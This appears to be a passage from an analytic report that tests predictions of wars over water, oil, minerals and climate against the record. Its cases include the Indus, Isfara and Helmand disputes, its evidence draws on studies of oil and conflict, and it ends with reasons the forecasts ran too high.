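On 22 April 2025 militants killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and said the next day that it was putting the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". Pakistan replied that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan with missiles, and the two countries fought with aircraft, drones and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May. At the time, the two governments together acknowledged fewer than a hundred deaths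 on their own sides, and India also claimed to have killed more than a hundred militants. Pakistan accused India of hitting part of a hydropower project, which India denied.

The treaty's suspension and the missile strikes were both responses to the killings at Pahalgam, and India had not yet taken any significant amount of Pakistan's water. A government spokesman repeated in June 2026 that the treaty would stay suspended until Pakistan completely stopped cross-border terrorism, according to IANS's *Indus Water Treaty Suspended Over Pakistan Terrorism* (2026). India was using the river to put pressure on Pakistan over terrorism, so this was not a water war, despite the timing. The fighting also fell well short of 1,000 battle deaths.

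So far the suspension's effects have been more formal than physical. India can use little more of the western rivers' water until it has reservoirs to store it (Hindustan Times, *17 months after abeyance*, 2026). Vatsa's *India-Pakistan Water Row* (2026) also says large-scale storage or diversion is years away. In the meantime India can change the timing of the flow, such as by emptying a reservoir to flush out silt and then refilling it. Pakistan has objected to silt flushing at the Salal dam and to a planned tunnel linking the Chenab, one of its rivers, to the Beas, one of India's.

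The treaty's legal position is unclear. Naho Mirumachi, who studies shared rivers at King's College London, argues that it remains in force because its text lets the parties modify or terminate it but has no provision for abeyance (King's Global Affairs, *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance*, 2026). India disagrees and has dismissed a court of arbitration's recent award as "null and void". In October 2026 its terms had not changed (Business Standard, *The river in between*, 2026).

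The Indus dispute is the most likely to get worse. Homer-Dixon dismissed the possibility of a war over the river because Pakistan was too weak to attack India, but he was writing before Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A weaker state with nuclear weapons may be more willing to take risks over something it considers vital. The first real test of the threat Pakistan made in April 2025 will come when India has built enough storage to dry out Pakistani fields in the planting season.

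### Border clashes on the Isfara and the Helmand

The fighting on the Isfara in April 2021, which killed 55 people, began with a quarrel over cameras at a water station. Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan fought again in September 2022, with heavier weapons and over a wider area. The two governments together reported just over 100 deaths, and Kyrgyzstan evacuated more than 130,000 people. This second, more violent clash began over where border guards had taken up positions, and water was at most in the background.

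The settlement also suggests that the border was the bigger problem. In March 2025 the two presidents signed a treaty that fixed the entire border, nearly 1,000 kilometres long, and exchanged some land. Related agreements covered roads and access to water facilities. If the Isfara had been the main issue, a deal on sharing the river should have been enough. Both clashes were too small to count as water wars, and the second was mainly about the border.

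The Helmand rises in Afghanistan and ends in wetlands on the border with Iran, where farmers and towns in the dry Sistan region depend on it. Under a 1973 treaty, Afghanistan owes Iran about 820 million cubic metres of water in a normal year and less in a dry one. The two governments therefore argue about how dry the year has been. Iran accuses the Taliban, who have governed Afghanistan since 2021, of holding water behind dams, while the Taliban blame drought.

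On 18 May 2023 Iran's president, Ebrahim Raisi, warned the Taliban to respect Iran's water rights and to let Iranian experts check the river. Nine days later border guards exchanged fire near the Helmand, and by official accounts two Iranians and one Taliban fighter died. Each side said the other had shot first. With three deaths, the clash was a militarised dispute rather than a war. The quarrel over water had certainly raised tension, and many people linked the fight to Raisi's warning, but neither government showed that the guards were fighting over water. They could also have been fighting over smuggling, refugees or disputed border posts.

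### How the cases fit Homer-Dixon's conditions

The table checks the modern cases against Homer-Dixon's four conditions for a river war.

| Dispute | Downstream country depends heavily on river | Downstream country is stronger | Upstream country can restrict flow | History of antagonism | Force used over water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan headwaters, 1964–67 | Yes (Israel) | Yes | Partly, if it had finished the diversion | Yes | Tank fire and air raids |
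| Nile, since 1979 | Yes (Egypt) | Yes, but less than before | Since 2020 | Yes | None |
| Indus, since 1960 | Yes (Pakistan) | No | Slightly, so far | Yes | None clearly over water |
| Isfara, 2021–22 | Locally (Tajikistan) | No clear advantage | Locally | Mostly local | Rockets and mortars in 2021 |
| Helmand, 2023 | In one region (Iran) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly one firefight |

The Jordan fits the conditions best, and it was the only river on which a government deliberately sent its forces to destroy a neighbour's waterworks. This supports the conditions only slightly, because the case isn't an independent test of them. Wolf mentions that Homer-Dixon cited the Jordan in the 1994 article, so Homer-Dixon knew about it when he drew up the conditions.

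The Isfara fits Homer-Dixon's conditions worst. The river crosses the border more than once, so each country is upstream of the other somewhere, and neither had the clear military superiority that he considered most important. Yet the deadliest fighting set off by water in any of these cases happened there. The conditions describe a government deciding whether to attack, so they are much less useful for explaining fighting that begins when villagers throw stones and soldiers join in.

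The conditions have never all been strong at the same time on the Nile. When Egypt was most dominant, Ethiopia had no large dam that could restrict the river. By the time Ethiopia had one, Egypt's advantage had shrunk and an attack would have flooded Sudan. The timing may not be a coincidence, because a weak upstream country has good reason to wait until its stronger neighbour is distracted to build a dam. This would help to explain why so few rivers meet all the conditions at once.

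### How the disputes escalated or stopped

Case histories can show the steps by which a dispute grows or dies down, which event counts and regressions leave out. During a drought in 1979, Jordan cleared the silted-up intake of its East Ghor Canal, then accused Israel of putting rocks back so that more water would flow downstream. Jordan moved troops up to the ceasefire line, and Israel mobilised in response. Urgent American mediation kept the dispute from escalating further. The Israeli officer in charge of the sector later told Wolf that when negotiators wanted to talk, one would shout across the river and they would meet on the rocks in midstream.

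Ten years earlier, poor information had made a dispute over the same canal worse. Israel bombed the canal twice in 1969, mainly to press Jordan's king to act against Palestinian fighters, but perhaps also because the river was low and Israel suspected Jordan of taking too much water. In secret talks, the Americans persuaded Israel that the drop was natural, and Jordan was able to repair the canal. This fits Tir and Stinnett's idea that monitoring helps keep the peace. The argument on the Helmand about whether a given year is dry fits it too.

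In several of these disputes, an outside power pressed for restraint or brokered talks. Nobody can say how much difference that made, because we can't observe what would have happened otherwise. Israel may have limited itself to tank fire in 1965 because of the American warning, as Wolf thinks, or it may not have wanted a wider war anyway.

Case histories are also easy to slant. Wolf admits that he picked the water incidents out of a much larger history, and he warns that doing this carelessly could "prove" that water drove the whole Arab-Israeli conflict. The same material could also be used to argue the opposite, that enemies always end up talking.

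Case histories also cannot show how often disputes escalate, because they leave out the disputes that stayed quiet. The 1979 stand-off is on record because two armies mobilised. If Jordan had cleared its canal that July without an argument, probably no one would have recorded it.

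## Predictions of wars over oil, minerals and climate

Forecasters have also predicted wars over oil, metals and a warming climate, with more mixed results. If those forecasts had been as exaggerated as the water ones, people might overestimate resource wars in general, and we could discount any new prediction of this kind.

### Three forecasts

In *The Coming Anarchy*, published in The Atlantic Monthly in 1994, the American journalist Robert Kaplan argued that the environment would be the main national-security issue of the early twenty-first century. He predicted that scarcity, overpopulation, disease and crime would break up weak states, starting with West Africa. Kaplan drew heavily on Homer-Dixon. He thought Egypt and Ethiopia might fight over the Nile, but he expected most of the violence to happen inside countries. He set no deadline, so any assessment of his prediction depends on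 the date chosen. Civil wars became less common in the decade after the essay, then more common in the 2010s.

In *Resource Wars* (2001), Michael Klare, a professor of peace studies in Massachusetts, argued more broadly that struggles over oil, water, minerals and timber would come to dominate conflict after the Cold War. He named the Persian Gulf, the Caspian and the South China Sea as places to watch for conflict over oil. Klare had once been a sceptic, writing in 1981 that the US Navy had "discovered a rationale for unlimited expansion" in the protection of imported raw materials. The political scientist Emily Meierding quotes the remark in *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion of her book on oil wars.

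The most precise forecast was of displacement, which writers often cited as a cause of future wars. In the mid-1990s the British ecologist Norman Myers estimated that the world had 25 million environmental refugees and that the number could double by 2010. The United Nations University repeated the 50 million figure in 2005, and the UN Environment Programme put a map of the threatened places on its website. It took the map down in 2011, after a journalist pointed out that several of those places had grown in population.

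Population growth is a poor test of the forecast, because a country can grow while many of its people leave. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre estimated that sudden disasters, mostly floods and storms, drove about 42 million people from their homes in 2010, which is close to the forecast of 50 million. But most of these people stayed in their own countries and many soon went home, so they were not refugees in the usual sense. Nobody had defined "environmental refugee" clearly enough to settle whether the forecast was right.

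### Wars to seize oil

Oil looks like the best candidate for a resource war. Economies and armies run on it, and Homer-Dixon thought a conqueror could turn oil into military strength much faster than it could turn cropland into military strength.

Meierding (2020), in *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, examined 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 over territory that contained oil or gas, or that people believed did. They range from Turkish jets entering Greek airspace to the two world wars. She found no "classic oil war", meaning a severe conflict in which countries fight to obtain oil. About 20 were minor clashes over oil, which she calls "oil spats". Most of these killed nobody, most involved countries that were already hostile, and none grew into a larger conflict.

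Oil did influence wars that had begun for other reasons. British troops seized Mosul at the end of the First World War, and during the Second World War, Germany drove into the Caucasus and Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies. Meierding argues that these countries would not have fought for oil if they had not already been at war. The argument is weakest for Japan, which was already fighting China but whose move on the oil brought in the United States. Someone could reasonably call that a new war with oil as a main cause.

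Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 is a harder case still. Meierding accepts that Saddam Hussein wanted to make Kuwait pump less oil, because low prices and huge debts were wrecking Iraq's economy. She doesn't count the invasion as a classic oil war because captured Iraqi records show a larger motive, which was Saddam's belief that the United States was engineering the crisis to overthrow him.

That is a stricter standard than the one this report uses for water wars, which requires only that control of water be *a* main cause. By the standard used for water, Kuwait was an oil war. There has therefore been at least one oil war since 1945 and no water wars. That is still very few oil wars, given how many countries need oil.

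Meierding's explanation for the low number resembles Wolf's argument that war is a poor way to get water. An invasion can wreck the wells. Local people resist the occupiers, other countries respond with sanctions or troops, and the foreign companies that finance and run much of the world's oil production stay away. A country that needs oil can usually buy it instead. In *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, she notes that states avoided classic oil wars both when a barrel cost less than $10 and when it cost more than $145, which is evidence against the idea that scarcity leads to fighting.

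Her count stops in 2010. *Oil war*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the 2026 United States intervention in Venezuela among the conflicts that people have described as oil wars. Meierding treats seizing oil fields and replacing a government to change how it handles its oil as separate routes to violence, and she thinks the United States may have attempted the second in Iraq in 2003. The prediction that great powers will use force against oil producers has a better record than the prediction that countries will conquer each other's oil fields.

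### Wars linked to oil

*Oil, Conflict, and U.S. National Interests* (Colgan 2013) links between a quarter and a half of all wars between states since 1973 to oil and calls oil a leading cause of war, which seems to contradict Meierding.

Jeff Colgan, a political scientist, counts eight ways in which oil can contribute to conflict, and seizing reserves is only one. In another, which he calls petro-aggression, oil money protects a leader from opposition at home, so the leader can take more risks abroad. Oil can also finance insurgents, draw outsiders into a producer's civil war, or make shipping lanes worth fighting over. Oil contributed to the 1991 Gulf War because the United States did not want Iraq to dominate the oil market. Colgan and Meierding agree that people often exaggerate the threat of wars over the possession of oil, and that oil can lead to war in other ways.

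So most of the disagreement is about the meaning of "over oil". The rest is about how much a link between oil and a war proves. With eight mechanisms to choose from, a researcher can connect oil to a war that would have happened anyway, and Colgan's wide range suggests that the coding involves a lot of judgement. His brief doesn't list the wars, so readers can't check them. Later work by Jang and Smith also suggests that his related finding, that oil states with revolutionary origins fight more wars, depends on two countries, Iran and Iraq.

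An equally broad count of wars linked to water would include the Six-Day War, but it would probably still be well below the count for oil, because rivers don't earn governments enough money to build up their militaries, as oil can.

### Oil near a border

If countries fight to take oil, they should fight more when the oil is easy to reach. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2013) tested this in *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars*, using 606 pairs of countries that share a border or lie within 400 miles of each other by sea. For each pair and year since 1946, they recorded how far each country's nearest oil field was from the other country, and whether the two had used force against each other, from a blockade or a clash up to full war.

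Oil could lead to war because its revenue buys weapons or because a neighbour wants to take it. The location of the fields should matter a great deal under the second explanation but not under the first, so distance helps to tell them apart.

The risk of hostilities between two countries varied with the location of their oil. With other factors at their average values, the yearly chance of hostilities was 3.1% if neither country had oil, 11.6% if one had oil right at the border, and near 3% if one had oil very far from the border. When both countries had oil, the risk was higher if only one of them had it near the border.

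The economists also found an effect on war itself. The yearly risk was 0.4% for an average pair of countries and 2.6% for a pair in which only one country had oil and that oil was at the border. This is the best statistical evidence against Meierding, but it rests on very few wars and comes mostly from comparing different pairs of countries. When the economists compared each pair only with itself over time, most of the estimates were in the same direction but lost statistical significance, because there were too few new oil discoveries and border changes.

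In *Claimability in International Relations* (2026), Kyosuke Kikuta avoided this problem by using records of more than 600,000 exploratory wells. Companies choose where to drill, but once they have drilled a certain number of wells, whether they hit a giant field is largely luck. Kikuta could therefore compare pairs of countries after a lucky find with pairs that had no such find.

He also mapped the areas that more than one state could claim under international norms, such as territory a country had lost, land where its ethnic kin lived, and overlapping zones at sea. A giant find in one of these areas raised the yearly likelihood of a militarised dispute by 11.69 percentage points, against an average of 4.6%. Finds elsewhere had no detectable effect. The result held when Kikuta left out fields within 100 kilometres of a border, so a neighbour's claim to the oil may matter more than how close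 the oil is.

Most of the increase came from minor clashes, and Kikuta found no effect on war. Kris Yotam's wiki nevertheless summarises the study as showing that war becomes more likely.

| Study | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meierding | Severe conflict to obtain oil | None, 1912–2010 |
| Meierding | Minor conflict to obtain oil | About 20 |
| Colgan | War with any of eight links to oil | A quarter to a half of wars since 1973 |
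| Caselli and colleagues | Use of force or war, for any reason | 3.1% a year without oil, 11.6% with one country's oil at the border |
| Kikuta | Militarised dispute, for any reason | Up 11.69 points after a giant find that two states can claim |
| Kikuta | War | No effect |

The evidence linking oil to low-level conflict is stronger than the evidence for shared rivers, which weakened once researchers accounted for the effects of being neighbours. Oil seems to worsen existing territorial disputes. It rarely creates new ones, and most countries have no such dispute for it to worsen. Kikuta reports that among pairs of countries with a realistic chance of conflict, 96% of the peaceful observations between 1946 and 2001 involved no recorded dispute over territory, sea or identity.

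### Climate and civil war

Researchers on climate and conflict contradicted one another for years. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) interviewed eleven leading scholars, including several who had published opposite conclusions, to find out where they agreed. Each interview lasted six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days. Their estimates cover only organised violence within countries, not wars between states.

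The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of conflict risk over the past century. They ranked it low on a list of sixteen causes. Poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of fighting mattered much more.

On average, the experts thought climate had substantially raised the risk in about 5% of past conflicts, but they put the probability of a substantial increase in conflict risk at 13% if the world warms by 2°C and 26% if it warms by 4°C. Individual estimates for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%. The experts assumed that societies would stay as rich or poor as they are now, which makes the question easier to answer but is unlikely to be true for a century.

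Hendrix (2019), one of the eleven experts, described this as a five-fold increase. 26 is about five times 5, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean five times as many wars. The experts estimated how likely climate was to make a substantial difference, and did not forecast the number of wars.

The geographer Mike Hulme argues in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage* that the study blurs the line between climate and climate change. The experts' estimates for the past include ordinary droughts and El Niño years, which would have happened without greenhouse gas emissions. The 3–20% is therefore not an estimate of the share of conflict risk that global warming has caused.

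Another criticism, made by Courtland Adams, Tobias Ide and colleagues in *Nature Climate Change* in 2018, is that researchers concentrated on countries that were already violent rather than those most exposed to climate change. Like case histories of river disputes, such research leaves out the cases where people responded to drought peacefully, by sharing water, moving their herds or queuing for food aid. Mach and colleagues concede that research has focused on cases in which climate led to conflict. This bias would tend to exaggerate the role of climate, yet the experts still judged that role to be small, so correcting for the bias would probably lower their estimate further.

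The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reached much the same view in a larger assessment in 2022. It concluded with high confidence that non-climatic factors are the main drivers of existing conflicts within countries. It also found that extreme weather had made some conflicts slightly longer, worse or more frequent, but that the statistical link was weak.

Predictions from the 1990s that climate would be a leading cause of war by now were wrong. Forecasts about a world 4°C warmer are untested, and past wars are poor evidence for judging them because no modern society has lived through comparable warming.

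### Rare earths

China's recent export controls are a good test of how states respond when a rival deliberately restricts something they need. Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics, and China does more than 90% of the refining, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the powerful magnets in electric cars and missiles. Carmakers warned of stoppages, and some factories shut briefly.

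In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, covering more elements and, for the first time, goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. This raised fears that China could decide which foreign factories and weapons makers got supplies. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff in reply. Within weeks the two countries struck a deal, and China suspended the new controls for a year.

The deal has held so far, though only through short extensions:

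- On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension ran out, China extended it to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes this as preserving part of the deal between the two presidents. The two governments were formalising a longer truce ahead of another meeting between them, as Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reports.
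- On 24 November China also extended a pause on its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, this time to 27 January. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from Chinese state media, adds that sales to American military users remain banned.
- The licences for the first seven rare earths never went away.

By late November 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times that year and planned to meet again at a G20 summit, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). The United States and China used licences, tariffs and summits in their dispute over critical minerals, and neither used force.

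China did use its minerals as a weapon, as some people expected, but the shooting war that others expected has not happened so far. This is only weak evidence against predictions of wars over minerals, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and the United States could not plausibly have captured mines and refineries inside China. We can infer little from this case about what a strong country would do if a weak neighbour with mines near the border cut off its supply.

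Predicting resource wars may also have made them slightly more likely. In *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, Meierding worries that the belief in oil wars could be self-fulfilling. Governments that expect others to grab resources may hoard them and restrict trade, which leaves fewer peaceful ways to get them. Export controls on metals, and on the advanced chips that contain some of them, make these goods harder to get through trade.

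### How far the water record is typical

The record of the water-wars predictions is most typical of forecasts that one state will invade another to take a resource. Such forecasts have also run too high for minerals and, to a lesser extent, for oil, where Iraq's invasion of Kuwait counts as a case and some Second World War campaigns arguably do. The forecast of 50 million refugees fits the pattern too, at least when people used it to warn of wars between countries.

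The pattern fits civil wars poorly. Caselli and colleagues note that researchers often link oil and minerals to fighting inside countries. Nicolas Berman and three other economists estimated in 2017 that rising mineral prices might explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries between 1997 and 2010. Klare's chapters on internal wars over minerals and timber have therefore proved more accurate than his chapters on rivers.

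One likely reason is that some resources are harder to take than others. A rebel group can hold a diamond field with a few hundred men and sell the stones across the nearest border. A state that wants its neighbour's river or oil faces the much larger obstacles that Wolf and Meierding describe.

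## Why the water forecasts ran too high

The obstacles to seizing a river are probably the main reason the water-wars predictions ran too high. Forecasters also overestimated how much water people would use and underestimated how well countries would cope with having less. They generalised from a few unusually hostile rivers and took angry speeches as a sign of coming war. Some forecasters had something to gain from sounding alarmed, although it is hard to show that this changed what they said.

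### Overestimates of demand

IWMI researchers Amarasinghe and Smakhtin (2014) found in *Global Water Demand Projections* that pre-1990 projections of the world's water use were 20% to 130% too high. The least accurate projection was 2.3 times actual use.

The early projections relied mainly on population growth, so they missed changes in how much water each person used. Pryor cites forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s of American water use in 2000, which differed by a factor of five and were almost all too high. Total American use fell in the last quarter of the century while the economy grew, and Pryor could not find anyone who had predicted the decline. The error was widely known by 2001, when the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, noted that nearly all recent projections had overestimated the increase in water use.

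High forecasts of water demand may help explain the war predictions of the 1980s and early 1990s, but they explain the later ones poorly. Projections made after 1990 used more sophisticated models and mostly ran too low. Smith, who summarised the review for IWMI, reports that they put India's water use 3% to 14% too low, though they put China's 7% to 11% too high. By 2014 the world's households were already using more water than the models had forecast for 2025. If demand forecasts had been driving the war predictions, those predictions should have become milder, but Annan, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Ban all issued new warnings after 2000.

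The amount of water people withdraw is also an imperfect measure of shortage. A country may use less than forecast because its farmers have become more efficient, or because its river has run dry. Even a perfect forecast of shortage would have been little help in predicting war, since dry basins were about as cooperative as most others in Yoffe and colleagues' data.

### Getting by with less water

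The older projections left out most of the ways people adapt to shortage, while some of the newer ones overestimated how much people would adapt. According to Smith, some forecasters expected the world to use up to 13% less irrigation water per person. Between 1995 and 2005, farm water use per person fell 12% in rich countries but only 3% worldwide.

A dry country can often adapt most easily by importing food. A common rule of thumb is that growing a tonne of grain takes about 1,000 cubic metres of water, though the amount varies a great deal with crop and climate. In the 1960s, Israel and Syria exchanged tank fire over an Arab plan to divert about 125 million cubic metres a year from the Jordan's headwaters. By the rule of thumb, that is enough water to grow 125,000 tonnes of grain. A government could have imported that much each year in two large cargo ships, at a cost of about $31 million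 if grain were $250 a tonne.

Egypt does this on a much larger scale. It imports more than 10 million tonnes of wheat in a typical year, which would take about 10 billion cubic metres of water to grow. That is nearly a fifth of the 55.5 billion cubic metres of Nile water that a 1959 agreement with Sudan allots to Egypt. A country can also save water by changing what it grows. Pryor cites estimates that producing a kilogram of beef takes 15,000 to 70,000 kilograms of water, while a kilogram of potatoes takes 500 to 1,500.

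Importing food has its own risks. About half of Egypt's wheat comes from Russia, and when drought and fires led Russia to ban grain exports in 2010, world wheat prices rose by 50%. The Association for Asian Studies therefore treats Egypt as a cautionary tale. Governments also dislike depending on other countries for food, and a poor country may run out of money to buy it. But these risks differ from the predicted wars over water. If Egypt's government could not afford wheat, it should worry about riots in Cairo, but it would have no reason to attack Ethiopia, because that would not lower the price of wheat.

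Farmers also needed less extra irrigation than the scarcity argument assumed. In 1992 the institute now called IWMI claimed that about 80% of the additional food the world would need by 2020–25 would depend on irrigation. Pryor calculated that the spread of irrigation between 1975 and 2000 had raised food production by only 6% to 10%, while better seed, fertiliser and farming methods had raised it by 60% to 64%. He suspected that the institute had focused on wheat and rice, which need a lot of water.

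Many countries waste so much water that they can cope with a shortage by wasting less. Crops benefit from less than half the water that farmers divert from reservoirs for irrigation. In California, towns could save up to a third of their water with existing technology, mostly for less than new supplies would cost, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Israel had about 198 cubic metres of renewable water per person in 2001, well below Pryor's threshold of 500 for chronic scarcity, and still ran a modern economy.

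The best objection is that some of this adaptation only postpones the problem. Many countries are pumping groundwater much faster than rain replaces it, so part of their present supply won't last. Adaptation explains why shortages have so far caused less trouble than forecasters expected, but it doesn't guarantee that the next fifty years will go as well.

### The price of war and the price of water

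*Using Economics for Sustainability, Efficient Management, and Conflict Resolution in Water* (Fisher and Huber-Lee, 2012) shows how little disputed water can be worth, building on a 1990 argument by the Israeli economist Gideon Fishelson. Desalinating seawater on the coast of Israel and Gaza cost at most about $0.60 per cubic metre, so nobody there should have paid more than that for water from elsewhere. Israelis and Palestinians both claim water in an aquifer under the hills. Pumping that water and carrying it to the coast cost about $0.40 per cubic metre, so owning it was worth at most $0.20 per cubic metre. Owning 100 million cubic metres a year, a large amount in this dispute, was therefore worth at most $20 million a year, far less than the price of a fighter plane.

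Desalination has become much cheaper since the predictions began. An older table that Pryor reproduces puts the cost of desalinating seawater at $1.30 to $8.00 per cubic metre in 1985 dollars, and in 1998 Wolf put it at about $1. Energy Monitor's *Is Desalination Expensive* gives a contract price of $0.41 per cubic metre for Israel's Sorek B plant. For Dubai's Hassyan plant, TRENDS MENA reports a winning bid of just under $0.37 and a construction cost of $914 million. Dubai plans to finish the plant in 2027, according to Dubai Media Office's *Saeed Al Tayer reviews progress on the first phase*. It will be able to produce about 300 million cubic metres a year, more than twice what the Arab diversion would have taken from the Jordan.

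War has not become cheaper. The Pentagon reportedly told Congress that the first six days of the 2026 war on Iran cost the United States $11.3 billion, a figure cited in CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update*. That is enough to build twelve plants like Hassyan. Most countries spend less on war than the United States does, but they also lose people and whatever the enemy destroys. The table uses Hassyan's price to show when desalination can replace a river.

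| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Six days of the US war on Iran, 2026 | $11.3 billion |
| Building the Hassyan plant | $0.9 billion |
| Desalinating 125 million m³, the yearly loss that the Jordan diversion threatened | $46 million a year |
| Desalinating 55.5 billion m³, Egypt's whole share of the Nile | $20 billion a year |

Desalination could easily have settled the Jordan dispute at today's prices, but it could not replace the Nile. Hardly any farmer could afford the water, even before paying to pump it inland. According to the United Nations' *Desalination and salt production (liquid salt)*, towns use 62.3% of the world's desalinated water and industry uses 30.2%, leaving less than 8% for everything else, including farms. A country that lost much of its river water would have to desalinate water for its cities and import more food.

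It would also need a coast. The country furthest downstream has the most reason to fight, and it usually has a coast because most rivers end in the sea. Egypt, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Iraq and Israel all do. The rivers of the Aral Sea basin are an exception.

A war might not even secure the water. Wolf points out that an invader would have to occupy the whole upstream watershed and drive out its people, because anyone left there could easily pollute the river. He also cites a study of eight wars that weaker states started against stronger ones between 1904 and 1982. None of the weaker states achieved their aims.

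Water is also easy to divide and pay for, which makes a bargain more attractive. Of the 145 treaties in Wolf's collection, 44 involve money. Thailand helped pay for a hydroelectric project in Laos in return for some of the power, and Sudan agreed in 1959 to lend water to Egypt. Jordan stores water in an Israeli lake under the two countries' 1994 peace treaty. In 1964 Iraq gave Kuwait water for free, "in brotherhood", and when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, it did so over oil and debt.

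Governments do, however, start wars that cost far more than they gain, so comparing costs is not enough to keep the peace. For this reason, Wolf mentions the economic case only tentatively. He notes that to make it properly, he would have to show that other wars had been worth their cost. Fisher and Huber-Lee likewise call the next water war a myth only if the parties think rationally, and they accept that people may value a particular spring for its history or religion. Comparing the cost of war with the value of water gives good reason to doubt that a government would plan a war to get water, but much less reason to doubt that fighting could break out as it did on the Isfara, where nobody seems to have planned it.

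### Theories built on a few tense rivers

Writers who predicted water wars nearly always used the Middle East as their example. After Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, several scholars proposed a "hydraulic imperative", the theory that Israel had conquered land mainly to get water. Wolf found no evidence for it. Even if the theory had been right, it would have described one country surrounded by enemies, and most countries that share a river are not in that position.

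The available cases were also unrepresentative. According to Wolf, foreign governments and lenders usually paid attention to a river only after a crisis, as they did on the Indus, the Jordan, the Nile and the Tigris-Euphrates. A researcher looking for well-documented rivers in 1990 would therefore have found mostly rivers that had been through a crisis. The Mekong was an exception. Its countries set up a joint committee in 1957, before any serious dispute, and the committee kept exchanging data throughout the Vietnam War.

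This bias continued after the 1990s. In WDRG's *Why are water wars back on the agenda?* (2018), 24 water researchers and practitioners complain that the BBC ran a series about a "water war" brewing on the Nile without mentioning the talks then under way. They also object to people looking for a water cause behind the wars in Syria, Yemen and Darfur.

The forecasters wanted to know where a war might start, so it made sense to study the worst cases. Their mistake was to apply what they learned to rivers in general. They also disagreed about which cases were worst. In the three lists of dangerous rivers that Pryor compares, Sandra Postel named five, Michael Klare four and Homer-Dixon one. The Nile is the only river on all three lists, and Egypt and Ethiopia have not fought over it.

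A biased sample can explain why people expected water wars on many continents, but not why the predictions also failed in the Middle East, including Boutros-Ghali's about his own region. The losses a war would bring and the alternatives to fighting probably mattered more there.

### Tension, base rates and overconfidence

Many forecasters also treated hostility as a step towards war. Wolf reviewed the literature and found that most of it was about political tension, or about armies using and attacking water supplies. One author listed "well-known examples" of water causing armed conflict, but only one of them, between Israel and Syria, involved fighting. Hostile words are common on shared rivers, but the Oregon State data show that military acts are rare.

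Water played a part in about 1% of the international crises in Wolf's count, and none of those crises became a water war. A forecaster who starts from a vivid story about a particular river, rather than from this base rate, can easily give war a much higher probability.

Research suggests that experts are generally overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Fewer than 60% of the statements to which officials gave a 90% chance were true. Even when officials were certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

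The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, where lower is better. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, better than 68% of the officials. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

Friedman also found that the officials were too ready to believe whatever statement he put to them. He asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. If the same bias affects forecasts about rivers, experts will give a higher chance of war when asked only "Will Egypt and Ethiopia go to war over the Nile?" than when asked about war, a treaty and continued stalemate together. Friedman suggests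 that this bias may contribute to threat inflation, meaning excessive certainty about ambiguous dangers, and to experts' tendency to overrate the chance that the status quo will change.

The study may not apply directly to the water forecasters, because the officials were answering a survey quickly, with nothing at stake, rather than writing an intelligence assessment. Most of the questions were also about present facts, although the officials did even worse on the forecasts. Studies of real assessments have had mixed results. Friedman cites one of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts covering the Middle East, where most water wars were predicted, which found that the analysts were underconfident. The US agencies' careful 2012 assessment was also right about water wars. Overconfidence seems more likely in a speech or an interview than in a report that colleagues have argued over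 for months.

Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the size of the error either. Suppose someone in 1995 had put the chance of a water war in the next decade at 90%. Correcting for the officials' average overconfidence would lower that to about 57%, still far above the 6% that the record suggests. Friedman advises treating an "unlikely" outcome as closer to 40% than 10%. This is sensible for questions like those in the survey, where the statements officials rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. But it would make a forecast of a water war much worse, because for rare events knowing the base rate matters more than lowering one's confidence.

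### Who gained from the warnings

David Katz argues in *Hydro-political hyperbole* (2011) that policymakers, academics, journalists and campaigners have incentives to stress or exaggerate the risk of water wars. His 2009 chapter, *Investigating incentives to exaggerate the risks of water wars*, also includes private companies.

Those who warn of water wars may each gain from doing so. A president who threatens war, as Sadat did, may frighten a neighbour out of building a dam. An official who wants foreign money for a river project has reason to talk about war, because such money tends to come after a crisis. WDRG says that alarming headlines bring news sites clicks and advertising, and that water threats help military and security organisations justify themselves. A scholar may get more citations, a charity more donations, and a company that builds desalination plants more orders.

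All this shows that people had a motive to exaggerate, but not that anyone did so because of it. Katz claims only that the incentives have "likely contributed" to an overemphasis on water wars. Proving it would require evidence that people gave lower estimates in private than in public, or that their forecasts changed when their incentives did. The closest evidence is Boccaletti's claim that Serageldin was not literally predicting a war and wanted to draw attention to how countries manage water. If so, Serageldin claimed more than he believed, for a purpose he thought good. But this is Boccaletti's interpretation, and in 2009 Serageldin still thought a river war possible in some circumstances.

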